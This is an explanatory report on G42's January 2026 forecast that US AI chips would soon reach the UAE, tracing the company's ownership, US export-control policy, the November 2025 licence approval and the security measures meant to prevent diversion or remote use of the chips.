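# G42's January 2026 forecast that advanced US AI chips would reach the UAE within months

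## What G42 said in January 2026, and who was saying it

G42 is an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Around 21 January 2026, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg Television that a first batch of advanced American AI chips would soon ship to the UAE. He was speaking in Davos, Switzerland, where the World Economic Forum holds its annual meeting. The chips were for the UAE-US AI Campus, a very large data centre site that G42 was building in the desert. Sending them there required permission from the US government, which had approved the sale in November 2025.

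*UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO* (Reddy, 2026), published by the Abu Dhabi news outlet Aletihad, gives the fullest account of the interview. Xiao told the presenter, Joumanna Bercetche, that the chips were "mostly Nvidia". Nvidia, an American company, leads the market for AI chips. He said G42 also had licences for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and from Cerebras, a smaller Californian chipmaker that G42 had backed as a start-up. He called the US approval a defining moment for the project, but added that in AI "nothing is ever entirely simple".

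Outlets reported the timing differently. Reddy wrote that the first batch would ship "within the next couple of months". The trade magazine OGN, citing Bloomberg TV, wrote "within months" in *UAE to get advanced AI chips*. Deep News' *G42 CEO*, an unsigned summary dated 21 January, gives "within the coming months". A listing of Bloomberg's own story on the technology news site Ben's Bites, *G42 CEO Peng Xiao says AI chip shipments from Nvidia*, describes the chips as "set to arrive in the UAE within the next few months". None of these quotes Xiao directly on the timing, so "couple" may be his word or Reddy's.

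It is safer to hold him to the looser wording, since it comes from the outlet that did the interview. A couple of months from Davos would end in late March, while a few months could extend to May. The timing also depends somewhat on whether the forecast refers to chips being shipped or arriving. Neither Reddy nor Deep News gives a size for the "first batch", so a fairly small delivery would have been enough to make the forecast true. The UAE's embassy in Washington announced a first delivery in May 2026, as quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

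In the same interview, Xiao made a second forecast, about the data centre campus that would house the chips. Companies measure such sites by the electrical power they can draw, which limits how many chips they can run. Xiao said the first 200 megawatts would also come online in the next couple of months (Deep News again has "the next few months"). After that, G42 planned to add between 200 and 500 megawatts every quarter until the campus reached its full 5 gigawatts. He said more than 7,000 workers and over 100 cranes were operating on the site around the clock.

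The first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total. The remaining 4,800 would take about two and a half years at 500 megawatts a quarter, or six years at 200 a quarter. Xiao spoke only of "the coming years".

The forecasts also depended on each other. A data centre's power and cooling can be ready before the servers arrive, but it can't do any work without servers. A delay in the shipment would therefore also delay the use of the first 200 megawatts. That first phase is part of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus that G42 is building for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and other partners.

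Xiao spent most of the rest of the interview arguing for building faster. He expected only a handful of large companies to keep investing heavily in training, the long computation that produces an AI model. But he said demand for inference, which is running the finished model for its users, already far outstripped supply, and that Abu Dhabi had the energy and network connections to serve nearly four billion people, from Singapore to Milan, without much delay. He rejected calls to pause AI development because he thought that if the United States and its allies stopped, others would continue and take the market.

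This is a commercial argument as well as a strategic one, because G42 had just won approval for chips and wanted more. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) had reported in November that the approved Nvidia chips would be enough for the first phase of the campus but well short of the company's ambitions. Xiao was also making the case to Washington in person. On 21 January he appeared at the UAE's pavilion in Davos with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and G42 (2026) issued a press release in which Sacks described the company as a critical partner. None of this makes the forecast wrong, and Xiao was probably as well placed as anyone outside the suppliers and the US government to know when the chips would leave. But he had good reason to present the project as moving quickly, and he did not fully control the shipping date.

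### The company and its owners

G42, in full Group 42 Holding, is a group of companies. It sells AI and computing services to governments and to industries including health, energy and finance. Its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud computing. Xiao has led G42 since its founding in 2018, according to MEED's *AI will disrupt every sector says G42 head* (2024).

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 began inside his conglomerate, Royal Group, and its main funding has always come from the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. These ties to the state could be reassuring when G42 asks for American chips, since the UAE government's own standing is at stake in how the company treats them. They could also be a reason for more care, since the line between the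 company and the state is hard to draw.

The other state-linked shareholder is Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. It took a minority stake in 2020 and, instead of paying cash, handed over two of its technology businesses, the IT services firm Injazat and the data centre operator Khazna (Khan, *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*).

In 2021, the private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in G42, becoming its first US investor. Middle East AI News points out that Mubadala, already a G42 shareholder, had announced a $2 billion investment in a Silver Lake fund a few months before. Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban, joined Sheikh Tahnoon and Xiao on the G42 board, along with the head of Mubadala and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department.

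Microsoft followed in 2024 with a $1.5 billion investment. It presented the deal as a way to bring data centres and cloud services to the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, with a further $1 billion fund for developers. The deal also tied G42 to one of the largest American technology companies while Washington was deciding how far to trust G42. In September 2026, *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面), still named Mubadala, Silver Lake and Microsoft as the investors. By then, G42 had opened early talks to raise billions of dollars more.

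Chips need data centres to house them, and Khazna, the operator that came from Mubadala, builds and runs data centres for other companies. In March 2025 G42 bought the Emirati telecoms group e&'s stake in Khazna for $2.2 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics. That left G42 as the majority owner. The same few investors are involved at nearly every level of the project. Khazna gained two minority shareholders at the same time as the buyout (Khazna, 2025): Silver Lake, which already owned part of G42, and MGX, an AI investment company that G42 and Mubadala had founded together.

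Accounts of G42's stake in Cerebras differ. An affiliate of G42 bought about 1% of the chipmaker for $40 million in 2021. By December 2025, Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). EnterpriseAM instead reports that a US government committee that reviews foreign investments investigated the holding and cleared it after Cerebras converted G42's stake into non-voting shares.

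The two accounts can't both be complete, and the share register that Cerebras has published doesn't settle which one is. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, lists the company's directors, top executives and every holder above 5%. G42 is not on the list, but a 1% stake would be too small to appear there. Cerebras also counted about 2 million non-voting shares, roughly 1% of the company, which would fit EnterpriseAM's account but doesn't prove it. Xiao's description in Davos of a company "we backed" fits either account.

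G42's purchases from Cerebras matter more than its shares in the company. According to EnterpriseAM, G42 supplied 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025, when the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi supplied another 62%. Semafor reported in December 2025 that Cerebras planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing in Abu Dhabi. An export licence for its chips was therefore very valuable to Cerebras as well as to the buyer.

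### Why a chip sale to Abu Dhabi needs a licence

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. A computer has to do an enormous number of multiplications and additions with them to produce an answer, and far more to train the model. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time.

AI chips need more than fast arithmetic. In their letter to investors, the founders of Cerebras call AI a "communication-bound problem", meaning that the work is limited by how fast numbers can travel between the chip, its memory and other chips. Their answer was a single chip the size of a dinner plate, 58 times larger than the leading conventional AI chip. Nvidia instead links many smaller chips closely together. Its GB300 system, the unit the US government used in G42's approval, comes in racks of 72 chips. A buyer on G42's scale therefore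 orders whole racks, which are heavy machinery and need a building, power and cooling.

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips because the same chips can serve a chatbot, a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls and decides which goods need permission to go to which destinations. Its rules define the most powerful AI chips by technical performance, whatever the brand, and group them with the servers that contain them as "advanced computing items". Since October 2023 those rules have covered sales to the UAE and many other countries besides China. They apply even though factories in Taiwan produce most of the chips, because they also cover goods made abroad with American technology.

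To sell such an item to a buyer in a covered country, the seller needs an export licence. This is permission from BIS to send the item to a named recipient, usually with conditions on how the recipient will guard and use it. A licence sets the maximum that can be sold and is not itself an order. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the November 2025 approval as allowing G42 to buy "up to" a set number of chips. After the licence is granted, the manufacturer still has to find room for the customer in its production queue and build the systems, and the customer has to meet the conditions. G42 already had permission when Xiao spoke in Davos, and he was estimating how long these remaining steps would take.

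The UAE is a partner of the United States, but it needs a licence for the chips mostly because of US concerns about China. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep an American lead in AI, as Fortune (2023) explained in a report on G42's decision to drop its Chinese partners. Controls on direct sales to China would achieve little if Chinese buyers could get the same chips, or the use of them, through a third country. The investigation into G42's holding in Cerebras arose from the same worry that G42's Chinese ties might give Beijing a way around the controls.

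In 2024 the Biden administration was weighing limits on sales by Nvidia and AMD to the Middle East, as NBC Washington reported. Xiao responded that the UAE could guarantee "the safety and the security" of any chips it received. The Commerce Department later approved the sale under President Trump, but made it conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

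## How the United States came to approve the chips

### The rules before May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended to the UAE a licence requirement that had applied to China for a year. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the rule covered every country in three groups of concern unless it also belonged to one of two groups of close partners. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives the UAE as an example because it was in a group of concern (D:4) and in neither partner group. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait were also covered, according to the list of about 45 countries in Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *In Three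 New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023), almost exactly two years before G42 won its approval.

The US rules identify advanced chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The top category of controlled chips starts at 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. Nvidia's next flagship, the H100, scores about three times as high.

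Some chips reached the UAE under President Biden. Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licences, and it reported using them to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s (Microsoft, 2025). *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that a September 2024 approval covered a facility that Microsoft operated as part of its partnership with G42. Microsoft ran its cloud there inside G42's data centre buildings. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 also obtained its own licences for Nvidia chips in the Biden years, but gives no quantity.

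Overall, Biden's officials slowed approvals considerably while they worked on a worldwide system, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV republished as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). That system was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, but companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could keep buying almost freely within those countries. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed shut out. The UAE was in the large group in between, where the rule capped each country's purchases.

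The cap was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie equated this with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips (*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. If the UAE government gave Washington suitable security assurances, BIS could double the cap, to about 100,000 chips.

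The rule also gave trusted companies a way to get chips beyond the country's cap. A data centre company in the UAE could apply to BIS to become a "validated end user", which meant accepting strict security measures and a review by several US agencies. If approved, it would get its own allowance, and chips under that allowance did not count towards the country's cap, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The allowance would grow from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. At Perkins Coie's conversion rate, the 2027 allowance is about 320,000 chips per company, more than six times the cap for the whole country. American cloud companies could also apply for validated status, which would let them place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in the UAE.

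The Diffusion Rule would have allowed very large data centres in Abu Dhabi, but only if BIS trusted the companies that owned the chips. It would also have deliberately kept G42 behind the leaders, because BIS set the allowances to match clusters about 12 months behind those it expected the most advanced models to need.

The caps never took effect. Commerce announced on 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). G42 still faced the 2023 requirement, however, and chip sales to the UAE still needed the government's approval,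 according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Without the cap, the amount was open to negotiation.

### What the two governments agreed in May 2025

President Trump was in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, the day the Diffusion Rule's requirements would have begun to apply. He and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the 5-gigawatt campus, and the two governments announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the campus agreement for the United States. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the G42 shareholder Mubadala, signed for the UAE, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*.

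Both governments published descriptions of what they had agreed. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it in partnership with several American companies. The campus's computing would be "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). In the same release, Lutnick went further and said that American companies would operate the data centres.

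The White House published the investment terms in *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, so a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would require at least a gigawatt in the United States. This added to a vaguer pledge, made in March 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to the American ones and to prevent diversion, the physical transfer of US technology to buyers Washington had not approved.

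None of these documents gives a number of chips. MEED noted at the time, in *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*, that the official American statements did not name the types of chip either. The well-known figure of 500,000 a year comes from the press. Two days before the unveiling, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, that the two sides were discussing annual imports of that many of the most advanced chips until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Their anonymous sources warned that the terms could still change.

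The figure of 500,000 chips a year is best read as a ceiling that American negotiators had in mind, since every shipment would still need a licence. Bloomberg wrote in October that the United States had "planned to approve" up to that many, and Chavez called the May agreement preliminary, noting that its duration and total quantity were uncertain. Later accounts often treat the figure as settled. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, for example, states that the agreement "allows" the UAE to import that many.

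The ceiling was a big increase from the US plan at one point before Trump's trip, which was to approve up to about 100,000 chips a year, according to Bloomberg. Some US officials felt the United States had not got enough in return for the increase, particularly on the UAE's ties with China.

Hawkins and her colleagues reported that G42's share over the life of the deal would be equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million H100 chips, around four times what Biden's Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. This comparison seems to assume that G42 would have passed BIS's security review. A quarter of that range is 250,000 to 375,000 chips, which fits the allowance of about 320,000 for a validated company but is far above the country cap of 50,000. If G42 had failed the review, the gap between the two policies would have been much larger.

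The White House and Bloomberg also described the promise to match investment differently. The White House said data centres in the two countries would match in size and power. Bloomberg reported in October that the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. These could be two descriptions of one promise, but they would work differently in practice. Data centres take years to build, so the UAE could match capacity gradually. If the match is in dollars, Commerce can hold back each batch of chips until it sees the money for that batch.

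It was also unclear who could buy the chips. Less than two weeks after the unveiling, the UAE's ambassador in Washington wrote of "approved UAE organizations acquiring regulated U.S. technologies" under a set of security controls called the Regulated Technology Environment (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). G42 was the obvious candidate. But Lutnick told lawmakers a few weeks after the trip that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator", and that the cloud service using them had to be American too. G42 could fit both descriptions if it owned its chips and had an American company run them, but it's harder to see how it could if it wanted to run its own cloud.

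### Why the chips did not follow

In late July, the two governments were still working to "get chips moving" (Combs, 2025, *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal*). By October, some Emirati officials had grown frustrated with the pace. Construction had meanwhile gone ahead, and in mid-October Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that the first fifth of the 1-gigawatt Stargate site was on schedule to open in 2026, although the export rules for its chips were still undefined.

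Money seems to have been the most immediate obstacle. The $1.4 trillion pledge was not divided into specific projects, so Commerce had little it could check. According to Middle East AI News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, voiced frustration in early October that deliveries were waiting for the UAE to finalise its investment commitments. The newsletter produces its articles with AI assistance and is a weak source on its own, but Bloomberg's reporting is consistent with its account. A US official told Bloomberg that the first licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount in the United States, and that the timing of further licences would depend partly on how those plans developed.

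Security was the other obstacle. Some Trump officials believed the May accord lacked sufficiently detailed conditions for chips going to a country with close ties to Beijing, according to Bloomberg. Chavez also found in October that the two governments, which had already announced the data centres, had not settled the detailed security conditions or how to enforce them.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted to move faster, arguing that American restrictions pushed Gulf countries towards China. But Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had offered customers in the UAE only a few thousand older chips, plus remote access to better ones in China, and had made little progress by July. Some of his colleagues took this as evidence that Huawei had limited ability to compete. Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted by Semafor, suggested that the delay may simply have been due to "bandwidth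 issues" in the administration.

### Licences for American companies, but not for G42

The first news of progress came on 9 October, when Bloomberg reported that BIS had recently issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, for American companies with projects in the UAE. Its sources named Oracle as one customer but would not list them all. None of the licences was for G42. This fit the May framework, under which American companies were to get four-fifths of the chips, and it let Commerce start with buyers it already knew how to supervise.

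Microsoft was very probably one of the others. It disclosed in early November that Commerce had approved its licences in September, and said it was the first company to get any for the UAE under Trump that year. Bloomberg also described the licences it reported as the first for Nvidia AI chips to the UAE since Trump took office, so the two accounts most likely describe the same round of approvals. Microsoft's new licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, this time in the form of Nvidia's GB300s. Since a GB300 is many times as powerful as an A100, the number of chips would be far smaller.

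Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) described this as nearly tripling Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. By Microsoft's own figures, adding 60,400 to the 21,500 it already had gives 81,900, almost four times the old total. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculates equivalence, but if it uses TPP, the new total would be about half the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country. Microsoft would have had its own allowance under the rule, however, if it had been validated.

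On 10 November, nine days before the United States approved chips for G42, Semafor published an interview with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a member of G42's board. Smith said Microsoft had been close to running out of capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said. He expected that "the day should come" for G42's own licences and thought it would help if more people in Washington knew what G42 had done on security, but he doubted that anyone could predict the timetable.

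G42 responded to being left out by stressing its security. A spokesperson told Semafor in October that the company could safely house, and own, the most advanced chips. The spokesperson said its controls were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions" and to give verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse. Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives had travelled to Washington repeatedly that year to make the case to Lutnick and others. The company was also working on alternatives by building computing capacity in the United States and cultivating AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as suppliers besides Nvidia.

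Semafor observed that G42 had little left to offer on security because its controls already met industry standards. Better controls would not have resolved the other objections to licensing the company. Commerce was waiting for investment in the United States, and Lutnick had described an American operator to lawmakers, which G42 was not. The Emirati state had to arrange the investment, but G42 was better placed than most companies to influence it because its chairman was also the national security adviser who had led the talks with Washington.

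### The approval of 19 November 2025

The US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 about six weeks after the October report. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the announcement to 19 November.

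The department cited the AI partnership agreements with the two countries and the goal of American dominance in AI, but did not explain why it licensed G42 after leaving it out of the earlier round. It also did not mention the American operator that Lutnick had called for in the summer, although the unpublished conditions may require one. Just Security wrote in 2026 that Commerce agreed to the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. That fits the October reports, but it is not known how much Emirati investment accompanied G42's licence. Just Security also noted that the approval followed Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase of a stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy.

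This was a partial success for G42. It could now own advanced chips under the Trump administration, instead of relying only on those that American companies installed in its buildings. But 35,000 is about a third of the 100,000 a year reportedly set aside for it in May. Humain got the same amount, even though the reported plans for the UAE were much further along than any published agreement on chip numbers for Saudi Arabia.

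On 19 November 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* called the decision "another milestone" in the partnership and said the campus remained on schedule. Danny Sebright, president of the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, welcomed a decision to authorise the "immediate export" of chips. Commerce had not used the word "immediate" and had given no delivery date. In his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman asked the Commerce Department to define the time between approval and delivery, partly because advanced chips quickly lose their advantage when newer ones appear. When Xiao made his forecast in Davos that month, there was no official schedule to compare it with.

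It is unclear when G42 received the licences for AMD and Cerebras chips that Xiao mentioned. Al Otaiba's November statement names both companies among the UAE's technology partners but does not mention licences for their products. The licences may have come with the same approval. Commerce authorised "advanced American semiconductors" and used the GB300 only as a unit of measurement, so a mixture of brands could fit within the total. They could also have been separate, in which case the 35,000 figure would understate what G42 was allowed to buy.

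Commerce did not publish the security and reporting requirements it attached to the approval. On the day of the announcement, BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about what those requirements would involve, so G42 may not have known the full requirements when it received permission.

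## The security conditions and what they can prevent

Chips sold to Abu Dhabi could end up serving China in two ways. One is diversion, in which someone ships them on to China without American permission. The other is remote access, in which the chips stay in Abu Dhabi and a user in China runs programs on them over a network.

An inspector can detect diversion by counting the servers and checking their serial numbers against an inventory. These checks can't detect remote access, because the servers stay in place, and a rack training a model for a company in Shenzhen looks the same as one working for a hospital in Abu Dhabi. Finding a Chinese user requires knowing who the customers are and roughly what they are running. A trained model is also easy to move, because it is a file that a customer can download without a customs inspection.

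Chip diversion is a serious problem worldwide. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by export control consultants, cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. In a large case from March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that servers had reached China through Southeast Asian intermediaries.

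Unlike a reseller that can disappear after a sale, G42 has a few large, well-known sites and wants to keep buying chips for years. Diverting enough chips to matter would be hard to hide at those sites, so remote access is probably the greater risk.

US law was also weaker on remote access when Commerce approved the chips for G42. Shipping an advanced chip to China without a licence was illegal, but renting one to a Chinese company often wasn't. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes BIS's May 2025 policy, under which a supplier might need a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that its chips would train AI models for a company headquartered in China. This applied only to models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it wouldn't have covered a Chinese firm training a shopping assistant.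 By late November 2026 Commerce had new rules on remote access, which Nvidia promised to apply worldwide, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026).

The conditions on G42's own licence therefore probably mattered more than the general law. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), when Commerce began considering some chip sales to China, a harder case than the UAE, it told exporters that licences would require buyers to screen their own customers, partly to stop companies tied to foreign militaries from using the chips remotely. Commerce probably asked for at least as much in Abu Dhabi.

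### The Regulated Technology Environment

To address both risks, G42 uses its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of rules, staff procedures and technical controls for the places where it keeps regulated American chips. G42 calls the RTE a "gold standard" developed under the guidance of both governments. It also says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures for federal computer systems.

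The US Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approval, and the State Department has described the RTE as operational, but almost everything more specific comes from G42, the UAE embassy or unnamed sources. After the approval, G42 (2025) announced that the RTE was "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines, which doesn't necessarily mean that BIS inspected and approved it. Alvarez & Marsal go further, calling the RTE "government-validated" and writing that BIS has referred to it as a model for future licence conditions. But they disclose that members of their team helped design the RTE while at another firm, and they also have a business interest in this kind of oversight.

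Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) gives the most detailed description of the controls, citing people familiar with the matter. They said that G42 had locked down its new data centres and built them entirely with Western hardware to avoid any hidden Chinese entry point. G42 also keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the buildings' other systems, such as security cameras and cooling. These systems contain computers too, so an intruder who got into a cooling controller might otherwise reach the servers.

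Locks and inventories mostly guard against diversion. G42 sees the results of these measures first, but outsiders can check them fairly easily. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) says BIS has an export control officer presence in the UAE, and Nvidia says it verifies shipments at customers' sites after delivery. Neither source says how often anyone has visited G42.

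G42 also screens workers and visitors, and it does not allow Chinese nationals to work in the data centres. The aim is to keep out people who could remove hardware or secretly open an account for someone else. A ban by nationality is a crude safeguard, since an intelligence service can recruit people from anywhere. Semafor does not mention any American role in vetting individual employees.

The most important control on remote access is customer screening. Semafor reported that G42 screens customers "extensively" but gave no criteria. In principle, G42 has to find out who owns a customer, where its parent company is based and what it wants the computing for. A Chinese buyer could evade the screening by using a front company with a clean record, or by buying from an approved customer. Alvarez & Marsal call the second method "vicarious use" and admit that it is difficult to observe in real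 time. It matters a lot in Abu Dhabi because the largest users of the campus will themselves serve millions of people. If OpenAI runs its models on chips in Stargate UAE, it will be better placed than G42 to know who is using them.

The next control is monitoring. G42 collects data on everything that happens inside its data centres and can watch for anomalies in real time. According to Semafor, these include changes in computing load that might mean a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This is plausible because a big training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from chatbot users rises and falls over the day. The pattern can therefore show what kind of work a customer is doing, but not who the work is for. As far as public accounts show, only G42's own staff see this data.

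Audits should reduce the need to take G42 at its word. In May 2025, Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments", but did not say who would do the auditing. G42 had already hired US Defense Department contractors to test its defences by attacking them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but such contractors report to the company that hired them.

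A supercomputer at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, operates under a stricter arrangement. Its US export licence comes with a security consultant approved by the Commerce Department. The consultant, Alvarez & Marsal, does not name anyone with the same role at G42. It also lists conflicts of interest among the unresolved questions for a wider system of this kind.

The last control is reporting to BIS. The public doesn't know how often G42 has to file reports or what they contain. They could be detailed records of customers and workloads, or little more than an annual inventory. This is probably the biggest gap in what outsiders know about the RTE, because how much BIS can see without an on-site inspection would depend on the reports.

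No one has published a list of penalties for breaking particular conditions. In general, BIS can fine companies and revoke licences. In February 2026 it imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegal exports. Alvarez & Marsal call this the second-largest civil penalty in the bureau's history. They also say the rules should spell out who is liable when something goes wrong at a large AI site, since the manufacturer, operator, auditor and host government are all involved.

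The worst penalty G42 could face for a serious breach would be losing access to future chips, which could leave most of its planned campus empty. That gives the company a strong reason to comply, as long as it believes the US government would notice a breach and be willing to punish such a large investor.

In July 2026, BIS temporarily stopped requiring licences for G42's chips. A condition written into a licence does not automatically cover chips that arrive without one. BIS said its general restrictions on end uses and end users still applied to G42, but it did not mention the RTE when explaining the rule.

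### The common operating picture

Under the RTE, American officials depend heavily on what G42 tells them. In February 2026 the company proposed a shared monitoring system, called the common operating picture, that would give them a more direct view.

G42 announced the plan on 23 February as part of its Assurance Compute Framework. The system would confirm where regulated chips were and who physically controlled them, give a continuous view of their authorised use, and include "structured engagement channels" with regulators. G42 also intended to use cryptography to track the use of its clusters down to the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

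The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. He said the system "could allow" American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). Helberg also called the system voluntary and a pilot for a potential model. *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (MEXC, 2026), a repost of an article by the Gulf business outlet AGBI, quotes him as calling it "unprecedented". He added that, if successful, it could spread to the other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

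Helberg was describing something G42 had agreed to build. In its own announcement, G42 likewise wrote of an "intent to develop and implement" the framework and of mechanisms it "intends to deploy". It published no technical design.

It's therefore hard to judge what token tracking would add. If every token came with a signed record of the account and cluster that produced it, an auditor could compare the total number of tokens with what the chips could have produced. A large gap would suggest that someone had used the chips for unrecorded work. But the records would not show who was behind an account. They would also work better for inference than for training, where the main product is a model rather than text.

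"Total transparency" would also conflict with another G42 product, software it built on Microsoft's encryption technology so that customers could use Microsoft's cloud without Microsoft being able to read their data. Semafor traced this work to the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that can require American cloud companies to hand over customers' data even when it is stored abroad. With G42's software, Microsoft would still have to comply, but the data it handed over would be encrypted. This appeals to governments that want to keep their data out of American hands, but they may be less keen on a system that shows American officials how they use their computing.

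Alvarez & Marsal see the same difficulty in all such schemes. To verify what a customer is doing, an operator can either inspect the inputs and outputs, which breaches the customer's confidentiality and possibly data protection law, or measure the activity from outside and infer what it is. Newer chips can help by proving cryptographically that an approved program is running, without exposing the data. Although the consultants argue that verification works, they still describe the verification of end use as "only partially solved".

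American and Emirati officials discussed G42's security at a joint working group meeting on 26 March. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department's account. The United States repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access" to American AI chips, "with demonstrable security compliance", and acknowledged G42's progress on its "already operational" RTE. But G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture as an additional mechanism.

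The two were at different stages because G42 can carry out most of the RTE alone in its own buildings, while the common operating picture needs other people's cooperation. The company had relied on the RTE measures to win chip licences under President Biden. For the common operating picture, chipmakers have to provide a reliable way to locate their products, customers have to accept that some information about their work will leave the building, and the governments have to agree on who may look at it. The February announcement was also only a month old.

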